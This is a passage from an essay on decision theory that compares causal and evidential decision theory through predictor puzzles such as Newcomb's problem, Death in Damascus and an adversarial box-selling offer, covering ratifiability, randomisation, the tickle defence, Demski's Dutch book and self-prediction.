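Schwarz is also dissatisfied with a theory that gives no answer in these cases, because he wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and such an agent has to do something even then. Of the options he considers (a dilemma, no answer, an indeterminate answer or a backup rule), only a backup rule could require the buyer to refuse. Under the others she will still act, but the theory gives her no reason to keep her dollar.

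Schwarz's case suggests such a rule. In it, Death foresees indecision perfectly but predicts straight decisions correctly only 60% of the time. A man who makes a straight choice of city will then believe that the other city offered him a 60% chance of surviving instead of 40%. But he can see in advance that he would believe this whichever city he chose, so it gives him no reason to prefer either.

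This reasoning could also lead someone to pass over a stable option. In Schwarz's case "Dionysos in Damascus", a man can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. The god Dionysos has probably foreseen where the man will go, even if indecision takes him there. If Dionysos forecast Aleppo or Damascus, he will meet the man there for a mildly unpleasant orgy. If Dionysos forecast Homs, he is about to release a gas that will kill everyone in Aleppo and Damascus. Whatever the forecast was, another god will torture the man if he goes to Homs.

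| | Forecast: Aleppo | Forecast: Damascus | Forecast: Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Only Homs is ratifiable, because once the man expects to go there, he expects gas in the other cities, and torture is better than gas. But it seems crazy to accept −20 when people who go to Aleppo usually lose 1. Schwarz can imagine defending Homs the way two-boxers defend taking both boxes, by saying that the forecast has already been made and the man should do the best he can with it. Schwarz can also imagine letting the man choose one of the other cities.

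One way to allow this is to test groups of options as well as single ones. If we suppose that the man goes to Aleppo or Damascus, those two are worth −0.5 on average and Homs is worth −10, so the pair passes the ratifiability test, although neither city passes it alone. The rule then selects the best group that passes. If indecision within that group is stable, the rule prescribes indecision. If not, the man may choose any member of the group.

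This rule gives a sensible result for Dionysos but doesn't help the buyer. Supposing that she buys one box or the other, the boxes are worth $0.50 on average and refusing is worth nothing, so the pair of boxes passes. Neither refusing alone nor refusing grouped with only one box passes. The rule therefore lets her buy either box even when the seller foresees how she will break the tie.

In his comments on the post, Gallow reaches his verdict on Dionysos differently. A man who chose Aleppo or Damascus would think he had done 9 better than if he had gone to Homs, while a man who chose Homs would think he had done only 5 better. So Gallow recommends Aleppo or Damascus. If dying from the gas were worth −30, the 5 would become 10, and he would recommend Homs.

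He also argues that the original problem does have an equilibrium, since a theorem of Brouwer's guarantees one for any list of options. If indecision is added to the Death in Damascus table as a third option, it is worth −10 wherever Death is, because Death will have foreseen the result. The equilibrium then gives no credence to the option "indecision" and one half to each city. But giving one half to each city is being undecided, so he thinks a theory that lists indecision as an option contradicts itself.

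Schwarz agrees to leave indecision off the list but rejects the equilibrium. It exists only if being torn between the cities has their average value, −5, but Death's foresight makes it −10. (His post mistakenly prints the average as 5 in one place.) Nor does it help to say that being undecided is just having certain credences. Suppose Death foresees the man's acts only 60% of the time, but Death's sister will kill him if he ends up unsure what he will do. He would then do better to settle on a city.

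Schwarz's argument seems stronger. Whether or not indecision counts as an option, the buyer's result depends on which box the seller left empty and which one she bought. A value for her state that ignores the connection between the two will be wrong.

### Giving the buyer a coin

The original offer excludes any coin that the seller can't predict. Suppose the buyer now has such a coin and can buy box 1 on heads and box 2 on tails. The seller can only guess, so the buyer would gain $0.50 on average, and EDT therefore recommends the toss. CDT never strictly prefers it, because it values the toss at the average of the two boxes' values, which can't exceed the higher of the two. When she is 90% sure that she will buy box 1, CDT values the toss at $0.50 and box 2 at $1.10, so she buys box 2. She is indifferent between tossing and buying a box directly only when the boxes are tied, and CDT then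 also allows her to break the tie alphabetically.

A tie is also not guaranteed. If box 1 always holds an extra cent, a buyer whose credence is one half values box 1 at $0.51 and the toss at $0.505. Under orthodox CDT, she therefore chooses box 1 and gives up the coin's protection for an expected gain of half a cent.

A theory that requires ratifiable choices does better here, because her only ratifiable option is to give each box an even chance. Halpern proves that some ratifiable option always exists if the agent can randomise and two conditions hold. First, randomising must have no consequences beyond those of the act it selects. Second, learning that she will toss a coin between two acts must give her no more evidence about the world than the average of what she would learn from each act, weighted by the coin's chances.

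A charge for randomising breaks the first condition, as Ahmed's fee does. Halpern gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player who randomises pays a small charge. Whatever strategy her opponent adopts, some single move does at least as well on average as any mixture and avoids the charge, so neither player randomises at equilibrium. But if neither randomises, at least one of them would do better by switching to another move. The game therefore has no equilibrium, however small the charge.

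Halpern breaks the second condition with a case involving a red box and a blue box. A predictor puts $1,000 in the box he expects the agent to leave, or in the red box if he expects her to randomise. An agent who will take red then prefers blue, while one who will take blue or randomise prefers red.

Sellers can exploit both gaps. Oesterheld and Conitzer first consider a seller who leaves both boxes empty if he predicts that the buyer will toss a coin. They argue that he should be able to predict the decision to toss a coin as well as any other decision, even if he may not be able to predict how it lands. A buyer who tosses a coin and buys a box will then usually lose her dollar, and no option is ratifiable any more.

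This alone does not reliably extract money from a follower of CDT, though, because she may decline to buy. CDT recommended a purchase in the original offer because at least one box was certain to be full. Let s be her credence that the seller predicted a toss. The probabilities that each box is full now add up to at least 1 − s, and the better box is worth at least

0.5 × (1 − s) × $3 − $1 = $0.50 − $1.50s

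above its price. If s is more than one third, this lower limit is negative. A buyer who thinks that the seller probably expects her to toss may then judge both boxes to be bad deals and walk away with her money.

The seller can respond by raising the prize enough to offset her suspicion. If she thinks it 50% likely that both boxes are empty, the better one still has at least a 25% chance of being full, and a $5 prize makes it worth at least $0.25 more than its price. A seller who is right 90% of the time would gain $0.50 on average from each sale. However, he would need to know how suspicious she was, which is much more than he needed to know for the original offer.

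In Oesterheld and Conitzer's simplest scheme, the seller watches the buyer. He fills the boxes as usual, but takes the money out if he sees her toss a coin, or if a brain scan shows her counting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Tossing then causes the boxes to be empty, so CDT values tossing and then buying at about −$1, and she won't do it. Without the coin, she faces the original offer, in which CDT recommends buying a box whatever she believes about the forecast.

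A defender of ratifiability could also ask that the buyer be able to make it unpredictable whether she is randomising at all. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one might as well deny that such predictors are possible or relevant. The request isn't absurd, since a person can toss a coin in private. But a seller could learn whether she is the kind of person who does so in the same way as the seller could learn her other habits.

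### A program whose code the seller has read

A deterministic computer program cannot hide how it breaks ties from a seller who knows its source code. The buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example is such a program. Suppose it calculates CDT values and finds a tie at $0.50. Another line of code must then select a box. If that line picks the lower-numbered box, the seller can read it. If it calls a pseudo-random number generator, which computes irregular-looking numbers from a starting value, the seller can run the generator from the same starting value and get the same number. In either case r is 1 and the program loses a dollar.

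The program might still assign a credence of one half to each box while it calculates. This would be consistent, and could be the best credence available to it before the last line runs. Schwarz's remark that indecision looks like chance to the agent applies here too, although the outcome is not a matter of chance. The result would change only if the program used a source of randomness outside its code that the seller could not copy or predict, and CDT gives the program no reason to prefer using one.

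### What she must believe about her tie-breaker

For the buyer to count on breaking even, she must believe that the seller's chance of forecasting how her tie will break is low enough. With a prize of X dollars, she breaks even or better if

r ≤ 1 − 1/X

The limit is two thirds for the $3 prize and just over 0.502 for a prize of $2.01. Because the seller sets the prize, to be safe against every version of the offer the buyer must believe that her tie-breaker is independent of everything his forecast was based on. Thinking that she is equally likely to buy either box isn't enough, because she could think so and still be certain that he has already predicted her choice correctly.

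The belief must also be true. If a buyer thinks her whims are pure chance, but the seller has watched her take the nearer tin for years, she expects to gain 50 cents but loses 40. Tossing a coin today gives her better grounds for the belief, as long as the seller couldn't predict the toss and hasn't arranged to punish her for using it.

If she correctly believes that he predicts how she will break ties three times in four, she knows that using her tie-breaker costs her 25 cents on average. Yet at one half, CDT still values each box at $0.50 above its price and refusing at $0, because it evaluates the boxes individually and not her way of choosing between them. To keep her dollar, she has to evaluate that way of choosing as well.

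## Where a predictor's advantage comes from

A seller who foresees how a buyer will break a tie knows something about her choice that she does not. Accuracy alone would not give him this advantage. Someone who predicts that she will eat breakfast tomorrow is almost certainly right, but she would learn nothing from the prediction because she already expects to eat breakfast.

A predictor has an informational advantage when the forecast would still be news about the act to someone who knew everything the decision maker knows. Write K for all that she knows when she chooses. Then, for some act A and some forecast F,

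P(A | F, K) ≠ P(A | K)

K includes her memories, her self-forecast and the state of her deliberation, so a predictor can lose its advantage over her when she notices one of her own habits.

Probabilistic dependence runs in both directions, so an equivalent condition is

P(F | A, K) ≠ P(F | K)

EDT uses the probability on the left, and CDT uses the one on the right. If the predictor has no advantage, the two probabilities are equal and the theories agree.

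In Newcomb's problem, EDT's recommendation depends on the size of the advantage. Let the gap be the probability that the million is there given that she takes one box, minus the probability that it is there given that she takes both. Then

EDT value of one box − EDT value of both boxes = $1,000,000 × gap − $1,000

EDT therefore recommends one box only if the gap is larger than 0.001.

### Two predictors and one inclination

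Suppose that a woman facing Newcomb's boxes notices that she is inclined to take one box, and that people follow such inclinations 80% of the time. The first predictor has only a scan that reads her inclination correctly 90% of the time, and it forecasts that she will do what the scan shows. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.9 whether she follows her inclination or not:

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

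Both boxes: 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000

EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. An onlooker who doesn't know her inclination would see a skilled predictor. If half of all people lean each way, the predictor correctly predicts 74% of one-box choices and 74% of two-box choices, so the onlooker would calculate an expected payoff of $740,000 for taking one box and $261,000 for taking both. But she knows her own inclination, so she shouldn't use those figures.

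The second predictor is right 90% of the time even given her inclination, whichever option she takes. If she takes both boxes, the probability that the million is there is only 0.1, so the expected payoffs under EDT are the usual $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

| | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the million if she takes one box | 0.9 | 0.9 |
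| Probability of the million if she takes both | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| EDT value of one box | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| EDT value of both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |
| Her credence in taking one box, if she learned that the forecast was one box | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| The same credence, if she learned that the forecast was both | 0.80 | 0.31 |

A seller who used the first predictor's method would lose money to a buyer who knew her own inclination. Suppose she is inclined towards box 1, he detects this nine times in ten, and he always forecasts that she will buy one of the two boxes. Box 2 then holds $3 with probability 0.9 whatever she does, and she makes $1.70 on average by buying it.

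### The tickle defence

Some philosophers have argued that a rational person who faces Newcomb's problem is always in the first situation, so EDT recommends both boxes after all. A medical example shows the idea. Susan enjoys smoking and believes that lung cancer is caused not by smoking but by a lesion that also makes people likely to smoke. Smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, but it wouldn't harm her, and almost everyone agrees she should smoke. EDT seems to recommend that she abstain.

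The tickle defence is the reply that the lesion makes people smoke by making them want cigarettes. Susan can feel whether she has this desire, the "tickle". Once she has felt it, she learns nothing more about the lesion by lighting a cigarette. The desire screens off the act from the lesion, meaning that the act and the lesion are independent given the desire.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses the general version, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. A literal tickle may be missing, but Eells thought that a sophisticated decision maker always has a "metatickle", a proposition that describes her own beliefs and desires. He assumed that whatever causes both the forecast and the act can influence a rational person's act only through her beliefs and desires, and that she knows this. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*,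 sets out the argument in a few lines. With T for the metatickle, C for the common cause and S for the state of the boxes:

1. Given her beliefs and desires, the common cause makes no further difference to what she does, so P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C).
2. Independence is symmetrical, so given T, her act is no evidence about C.
3. The act was evidence about the boxes only because it was evidence about C, so P(S | A, T) = P(S | T).

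If she knows T, EDT uses the same probabilities as CDT and recommends taking both boxes. By this argument, a predictor who works from the causes of an agent's beliefs and desires has no informational advantage over an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires.

Neal doubts the first step, because a lesion might affect which decision theory a person finds convincing. Eells had ruled this out by assuming that everyone involved is rational and so uses the correct rule. Neal answers that they would all have to be right about which rule is correct, and the long debate over Newcomb's problem shows that careful people can be wrong about this for decades.

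Arif Ahmed excludes it for a different reason. The lesion would have to increase smoking even among people who have never heard of the correlation, and CDT and EDT recommend the same choice for them. Neal therefore imagines a population in which everyone knows about the correlation, everyone wants to smoke, and interviews find no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and abstainers. Only a difference in their decision rules could then explain the correlation. In this population, Susan has no informative tickle before she decides, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining, but Neal still thinks she should smoke.

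Newcomb's problem is more like Neal's population than like the original example. It specifies what participants believe about the boxes and that they want the money, so the differences between one-boxers and two-boxers probably come from how they reason.

David Lewis objected more broadly that decision theory should also provide advice for people who are only partly rational, though he accepted that a fully rational person who knows her own mind cannot face a Newcomb problem. A partly rational person may be unable to tell how strong her desires are until she acts. Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since it requires people to weigh every relevant causal relationship, and that a fair comparison uses the best version of each theory. This is a reasonable way to compare theories, but a seller deals with actual buyers and can profit from the partly rational people Lewis described.

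Ahmed applies the idea of a known inclination to an experiment by the psychologists Shafir and Tversky. They told 40 people that a computer program, which didn't actually exist, had analysed their answers to earlier questions and predicted whether they would take one box or two. 65% of the participants took one box. Ahmed suspects that they thought the program had detected their initial inclinations. If so, they knew those inclinations too, and EDT would have recommended both boxes. Neal agrees with the inference but sees little reason to think that the participants believed the program had detected their inclinations.

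### Whether deliberation closes the gap

Eells assumed that a person knows her own beliefs and desires by the end of deliberation. Skyrms questioned whether an EDT deliberator would reach that point. In his model, she becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher EDT value. He represented the tickle defence by supposing that the difference between the acts' EDT values shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act.

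For example, let x be her credence that she will take both boxes, and let the gap be 3.2 × x × (1 − x). At x = 0.5 the gap is 0.8, as it is for a 90% accurate predictor, and taking one box looks better by $799,000. So x falls, and the gap shrinks. When x reaches about 0.0003, the gap is 0.001 and the two options are tied. If x fell any further, taking both boxes would look better and x would rise again. She therefore ends up about 99.97% sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain of taking both boxes only if she starts more than 99.97% sure that she will.

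Huttegger thinks this model ends her deliberation too early. The gap shrinks because she is learning about her own mind, and she can keep learning when the options are tied. In his model, the gap closes as she deliberates, whatever her act credences are. She may lean towards one box for a long time, because even with a gap of 0.1, taking one box is better by $99,000. But once the gap falls below 0.001, taking both is better, and at zero it is better by the full $1,000. She ends up certain that she will take both, wherever she started.

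Eells suggested another remedy, in which the urgency of acting ends the agent's indecision. Huttegger objects that an attitude towards deadlines isn't part of evidential decision theory, so Eells in effect proposed a new theory.

Huttegger's result depends on the assumption that reflection can uncover everything that links an agent's act to the predictor's forecast. He accepts that this assumption fails if she believes the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. He says such an agent doesn't see herself as acting with "integrity", because she thinks something besides her credences, her values and her decision rule influences her choice. A follower of CDT in the same position takes both boxes anyway, but she too must believe that hidden factors influence her.

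EDT and CDT still recommend different choices if the predictor does even slightly better than chance after the agent has learned all she can about herself, so the predictor needs very little knowledge that the agent lacks. Huttegger's model shows what follows if reflection removes this advantage, but it gives no independent reason to expect reflection to do so.

Khan finds that closing the gap doesn't reconcile the theories in Death in Damascus. Let survival be worth 10 to a woman called Tereza, and let the journey to Aleppo cost 1. Under EDT,

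Stay: 10 × P(Death in Aleppo | she stays)

Flee: 9 − 10 × P(Death in Aleppo | she flees)

The options are tied when the two probabilities add up to 0.9. If Death is right 99% of the time, the probabilities start at 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1. If reflection moves them towards each other at the same speed, their sum remains 1, staying remains better by 1, and Tereza becomes certain that she will stay. Deliberational CDT instead leaves her undecided, with a credence in fleeing of just under one half. If the two probabilities moved at different speeds, following EDT could lead her to flee. Her choice can therefore depend on exactly how she learns about herself, which the tickle defence doesn't specify.

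### What the decision maker knows about the method

Neal works out how the advantage of his category-based predictor depends on what the participants know about its method. In one example, 80% of people belong to a large category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a small category in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the small category and for a random 13.9% of the large one. It correctly predicts the choices of 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

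Suppose a participant knows all these figures. She may or may not also know which category she belongs to.

| What she knows about her category | Probability of the million if she takes one box | Probability if she takes both | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.23 | $770,000 | $231,000 |
| She is in the large one | 0.139 | 0.139 | $139,000 | $140,000 |
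| She is in the small one | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The predictor uses the same method in every row, but it has an informational advantage only over people who don't know their own category. People could easily be unaware of a category that depends on brain volume or gene variants, but not of one that depends on age or birthplace.

Neal criticises a story meant to make fun of a contestant on a game show. An oracle has asked her only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She takes both boxes while her classmates nod, and she finds the opaque box empty. Neal argues that because she knew nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, she could have inferred before choosing that the opaque box was empty. Taking only one box would have cost her $1,000 and given her no new information.

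A participant may also know her category without knowing how its members usually choose. Her own choice is then evidence of how they choose, and so of what the predictor forecast. Neal calculates that if there are two equally large categories and nothing else distinguishes them, a predictor with 70% accuracy overall is also 70% likely to be right from her point of view. If the categories contain 80% and 20% of people, the figure is about 72% for someone in the larger category and 63% in the smaller.

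Neal thinks that private knowledge is the biggest threat to a genuine Newcomb problem. For example, a participant may have developed a headache while deliberating, or thought of an unusual argument for taking both boxes. In one of his calculations, a participant who has a private trait shared by 20% of people should lower her estimate of the predictor's accuracy from 70% to about 56%. The predictor would still be right about 12 percentage points more often than wrong, so evidential decision theory still recommends taking one box by a wide margin.

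### Slips, exploration and unfinished calculations

Even someone who knew all her own beliefs and desires, her decision rule and how she breaks ties could be at a disadvantage against a predictor. One reason is that people sometimes do something other than what they decided to do. A woman may decide not to press a button and then have a seizure that makes her hand hit it. A doctor who has seen a scan of her brain might foresee this, but she could not foresee it by reflecting on her reasons. Eells assumed that the causes of an act always work through the agent's beliefs and desires, but the seizure does not.

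Slips can also distort EDT's evaluation of an option. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a machine that almost always takes the left of two paths. On rare occasions, a cosmic ray damages its circuits and could send it to the right, with many other bad effects. Suppose that going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and a hit from a cosmic ray costs a further 1,000. A hit has a probability of one in a million and always sends the machine right. Without a hit, it goes right one time in a billion. Then

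P(hit | right) = 1,000 / 1,001 = 0.999

EDT therefore values going right at about −1,009, and CDT at about −10. Demski and Garrabrant think a machine that always goes left because of the EDT figure is making a mistake, since going right on purpose would not damage its circuits.

A predictor can also gain an advantage from a learning system's random exploration. A system that always takes what seems to be the best option may never learn what the other options would do. Under epsilon-exploration, the system takes each option with at least a small probability ε. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this works only if the system can't predict when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a special case and fail to apply what it learned to its ordinary choices. Its designers therefore deliberately keep it from predicting some of its own actions, but a predictor with a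 copy of its random numbers could still predict them.

A system that explores can also learn the wrong lesson when others predict its behavior. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an applicant for a security guard job faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may not foresee a single exploratory theft, or may not think it worth punishing. Stealing then looks profitable when the applicant tries it at random, but an applicant whose policy was to steal wouldn't get the job.

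A decision maker who never slips and doesn't choose randomly may still be unable to calculate her decision before she makes it. A complete model of herself would have to be as large as she is. A program that tried to predict its choice by simulating itself would also have to simulate that simulation, and so would never finish. It has to estimate its choice instead, while a predictor with a faster computer can run the program and see what it chooses.

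A comment on the online question *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* proposes a game that exploits such estimates without a forecaster. Many followers of CDT each choose "sensible" or "exceptional". Choosing "sensible" earns $1. Everyone who made the majority choice then loses $2, and everyone in the minority gains $2. If a player's credence that the majority will choose "sensible" is q, CDT gives

Sensible: $3 − $4q

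Exceptional: $4q − $2

The better option is always worth at least 50 cents, so CDT recommends playing. But if the players all estimate q the same way, they all make the same choice, and each loses $1 or $2. According to the comment, the players might split about evenly after enough rounds. The organiser would then pay out about 50 cents a player.

### Knowing one's act too early

An agent that works out what it will do before it evaluates its options may be unable to evaluate the ones it won't take, as in the five-and-ten problem. There, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 note or a $10 note, so it should take the $10. But if it knows enough about itself to be certain which note it will take, the other option has probability zero, and EDT can't give that option a value.

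Demski and Garrabrant describe a worse version for an agent that reasons by proof. The agent knows its own source code. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider this statement:

If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0.

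Suppose the statement has a proof. A long enough search will find it, and the agent will take the $5. The first half of the statement is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and the agent can prove this conditional.

By Löb's theorem, if one can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", one can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore finds a proof that the $10 option is worth nothing, and takes the $5 because of it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It works only because the agent takes the $5, and thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake.

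Some uncertainty about its own act lets EDT value both notes, but doesn't guarantee that the values are sensible. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. If its only doubt is about hardware faults, it may judge the $10 option by what would happen after a fault, as the machine does with the right-hand path. People take the $10 without difficulty, though Demski and Garrabrant think nobody yet has a good formal account of how.

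### Demski's Dutch book

Demski has argued separately that uncertainty about one's own act exposes a follower of CDT to a Dutch book, a set of deals that each look acceptable when offered but together guarantee a loss. The argument applies to any act with positive probability whose CDT and EDT values differ.

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer is a convenient example. When she is equally likely to buy either box, CDT values box 1 at 50 cents above its price, but on the supposition that she buys it, she expects to lose 25 cents. A bookmaker can use the difference as follows:

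1. Before she chooses, he offers her a contract for 20 cents. It applies only if she buys box 1, and it pays her 50 cents minus whatever she makes on the box. If the box is empty, she has lost $1 and the contract pays her $1.50. If it is full, she has made $2 and owes him $1.50.
2. She values the contract by her conditional probabilities, as she would a bet on anything else. Given that she buys box 1, it is empty with probability 0.75, so the contract is worth 0.75 × $1.50 − 0.25 × $1.50 = $0.75. She is 50% likely to buy box 1, which makes the contract worth 37.5 cents now. She pays the 20 cents.
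3. While she is choosing, he offers to buy the contract back for 10 cents. Each of her options now comes in two versions, one with the sale and one without.
4. When she considers buying box 1, CDT gives it an even chance of being full, so the contract seems worthless. When she considers buying box 2 or refusing, the contract doesn't apply and is worthless for that reason. CDT therefore recommends selling it back whichever option she takes.
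5. She has paid 20 cents and received 10. She loses 10 cents whatever she does and whatever the boxes contain.

In general, the contract is worth the probability of the act multiplied by the difference between the act's CDT and EDT values. If the EDT value is higher, the bookmaker reverses the payments.

The bookmaker needs only the buyer's own CDT and EDT values. He doesn't need to know which box she will buy, so he has no informational advantage. But the two values differ only because the seller does have one. If the seller's forecast gave no information about her choice, the values would be the same and the bookmaker would have no difference to exploit.

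The argument assumes that holding the contract doesn't change the buyer's act credences. Demski defends this by pointing out that other Dutch book arguments make the same assumption, that the stakes can be tiny, and that the contract seems worthless to her when she chooses. She might also decline the contract because she foresees selling it at a loss. An earlier version of the argument avoids this problem by making the second deal available whether or not she accepts the first. Refusing the first deal then doesn't help her avoid the second, and the first still looks worth taking.

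The cosmic-ray machine is a harder test. A critic of the earlier version objected that a bookmaker would have to pay the machine to go right, and that a large enough payment would make it go right on purpose, so going right would no longer be a sign of damage. Demski replied with bets too small to change the machine's path. Before it chooses, the machine can pay one millionth of a unit for a contract that pays 2 units if it goes right and a ray has hit it. The contract is worth about two millionths, so the machine buys it. While choosing, it can sell the contract for a tenth of a millionth. If it goes left, the contract pays nothing, so CDT recommends going left and selling, which leaves the machine with a loss of nine tenths of a millionth.

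This has a good answer within CDT. The machine sells the contract only because it treats going left as guaranteed by its decision. If its options are instead decisions, which a cosmic ray may interfere with, then the contract is still worth about two millionths after the machine decides to go left. It therefore keeps the contract and loses nothing on average. This answer works for slips in general, but it doesn't help the buyer, who is uncertain which decision she will make.

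The machine also raises a doubt about Demski's conclusion. He concludes only that an act's causal value should equal its conditional value if the act has a positive probability, not that EDT is better than CDT. For the machine, this would mean valuing the right-hand path at about −1,009, which is the kind of reasoning Demski and Garrabrant criticise. Demski partly answers this by arguing that the possible loss shrinks as the act becomes less likely, so a decision maker with limited computing power could tolerate large differences between the two values for very unlikely acts.

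Another objection is that exploration can keep these trades from being a Dutch book. Suppose an agent always decides against a certain option but takes it one time in a hundred because it explores, and the option's two values differ by 75 cents. The contract is then worth 0.75 cents. The agent buys it for 0.6 cents, and when it decides on its preferred option, it also decides to sell the contract back for 0.3 cents. In 99 rounds out of 100, it loses 0.3 cents on a contract that wouldn't have paid anything. In the remaining round, exploration overrides the whole decision, including the sale, and the contract pays 75 cents on average. Over 100 rounds, the agent gains about 45 cents.

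Demski concedes that the bookmaker doesn't exploit this agent, but replies that CDT is a theory of what any agent should do, including one that explores, and still recommends the losing deals. The critic had already considered an agent that can decide separately whether to sell in the exploratory rounds. The critic argued that this agent should not use the value of choosing the option deliberately, because it isn't choosing deliberately in those rounds. This seems right, so Demski's reply is weak when exploration is the only source of uncertainty.

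His argument is stronger when the uncertainty comes from an unfinished calculation. A buyer who hasn't yet worked out which box CDT will favour is uncertain about her decision itself. She decides about the sale together with the box, so the bookmaker makes his 10 cents whichever box she settles on.

A defender of CDT could insist that a rational person always knows what she will do. The contract would then be worth nothing for any act she won't perform, and the CDT and EDT values would be the same for the act she will perform. Demski accepts that this blocks the Dutch book, but he doubts that realistic agents are ever so certain. The defender would also have to give up the usual CDT account of Death in Damascus, in which the man is unsure where he will go, and would still have to explain how to value an option with probability zero, such as the $10 note.

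## Forecasting one's own later choices

A decision maker often has to predict her own later choices. Suppose a student has an exam tomorrow and an invitation to a party tonight. Her first choice is to go and leave at ten, her second is to stay at home, and her last is to stay at the party until two. But once she is there, she will want to stay until two.

There are three standard ways to handle such a problem. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes that she will carry it out, so the naive student goes to the party and stays until two. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will choose later and takes the best first step given that prediction, so the sophisticated student stays at home. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it, even if she would choose differently if she reconsidered later, so the resolute student goes and leaves at ten. Oesterheld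 and Conitzer credit the best-known account of resolute choice to a 1990 book by the philosopher Edward McClennen.

### Paying to avoid Tuesday's boxes

Oesterheld and Conitzer use a two-day version of their offer to turn the buyer's average loss into a guaranteed one. The seller makes his forecast on Sunday and will offer the two boxes on Tuesday, on the usual terms. On Monday, he tells the buyer that he will cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. He doesn't try to predict whether she will pay, and she cannot commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

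She could turn down both offers and lose nothing. But suppose she follows orthodox CDT and knows that she will buy one of the boxes on Tuesday. Let c again be her credence that it will be box 1. Whichever box she buys will be full with probability 0.25, so on Monday she values going ahead at

c × (−$0.25) + (1 − c) × (−$0.25) = −$0.25

Paying costs only $0.20, so CDT recommends paying.

The credence c determines which box looks better on Tuesday, but it makes no difference on Monday. On Monday, Tuesday's purchase is an event she expects rather than one of her options, so she uses the probability that a box is full given that she buys it. On Tuesday the purchase is an option, and under CDT she should use the probability she had before taking the purchase into account. Her evidence about the boxes and her desire for money are the same on both days.

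What she loses depends on what she would do on Tuesday and what she expects to do.

| What she would do on Tuesday | What she expects on Monday | What she does on Monday | Her result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a box | To buy a box | Pays | −$0.20 for certain |
| Buy a box | To decline | Doesn't pay | −$0.25 on average |
| Decline | To decline | Doesn't pay | $0 |
| Decline | To buy a box | Pays | −$0.20 for certain |

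Among people who would buy a box, the one who forecasts this accurately does 5 cents better on average than the one who expects to decline. Her forecast limits her loss but also makes it certain, while the one who expects to decline has a one-in-four chance of making $2. The person in the last row loses 20 cents because her forecast is false. She will never discover the error, because paying cancels the choice that would have tested her forecast.

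Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone who followed EDT on Monday, and knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday, would also pay, so the payment does not depend on following CDT on Monday. If the seller expects her to buy a box, he hopes she will turn down Monday's offer, since he makes 25 cents on average from the boxes and only 20 from the cancellation.

They call the two offers together a Dutch book. One might object that in a true Dutch book the bookmaker knows no more than his customer, while this seller has a forecast of her choice. They answer that someone else could make the forecast, fill the boxes and give them to the seller closed. The seller then knows exactly as much about their contents as she does, and still collects his 20 cents.

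The order of the offers matters. Suppose instead that the seller lets her return a box after buying it, for a fee of 20 cents. Once she has bought a box, she thinks it is worth 75 cents, so she returns it and gets back 80 cents of her dollar. A naive buyer therefore loses 20 cents for certain. A sophisticated buyer foresees that she would return any box she bought, so she doesn't buy one. An accurate forecast protects her completely here because she can refuse for free, whereas in the Monday version she can act on it only by paying.

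### Coping with a bad choice one expects to make

Schwarz thinks it may be quite reasonable for the agent to pay the $0.20. She has no reason to pay if she expects to decline on Tuesday, or to stay undecided and make a profit, but paying makes sense if, for some reason, she thinks she will buy a box. The form of CDT that Schwarz prefers would not have recommended buying one, so he denies that it has approved a series of choices that adds up to a sure loss.

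People take precautions of this kind against themselves. In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, Stephen White asks when this is justified. He considers cases where the best course has two steps and the person can take both, but taking only the first would be worse than taking neither. In one example, the best thing you could do on Mother's Day is call your mother and be kind to her. But you usually end up saying something cruel when you call, so you consider sending an email instead.

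One view is that you should choose the option with the highest expected value, treating your own later conduct as one more uncertain event. Suppose a kind call is worth 10, an email 4 and a cruel call −10, and you are 60% sure you would be cruel if you called. Calling then has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so you should send the email. White agrees about the email but rejects the general view because of a second case.

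Pierre has promised to keep a friend's embarrassing secret, but he is bad at keeping secrets and expects to let it out eventually. If he tells it tonight, he can at least get a laugh. Suppose keeping the secret is worth 10, telling it tonight −8 and telling it later to no purpose −10, and he is 95% sure that he would tell it later if he didn't tell it tonight. Trying to keep it is then worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 10 = −9, which is worse than −8, so by this calculation he should tell it tonight. White thinks that Pierre would then merely be acquiescing in his fault, whereas the person who sends the email is coping with hers.

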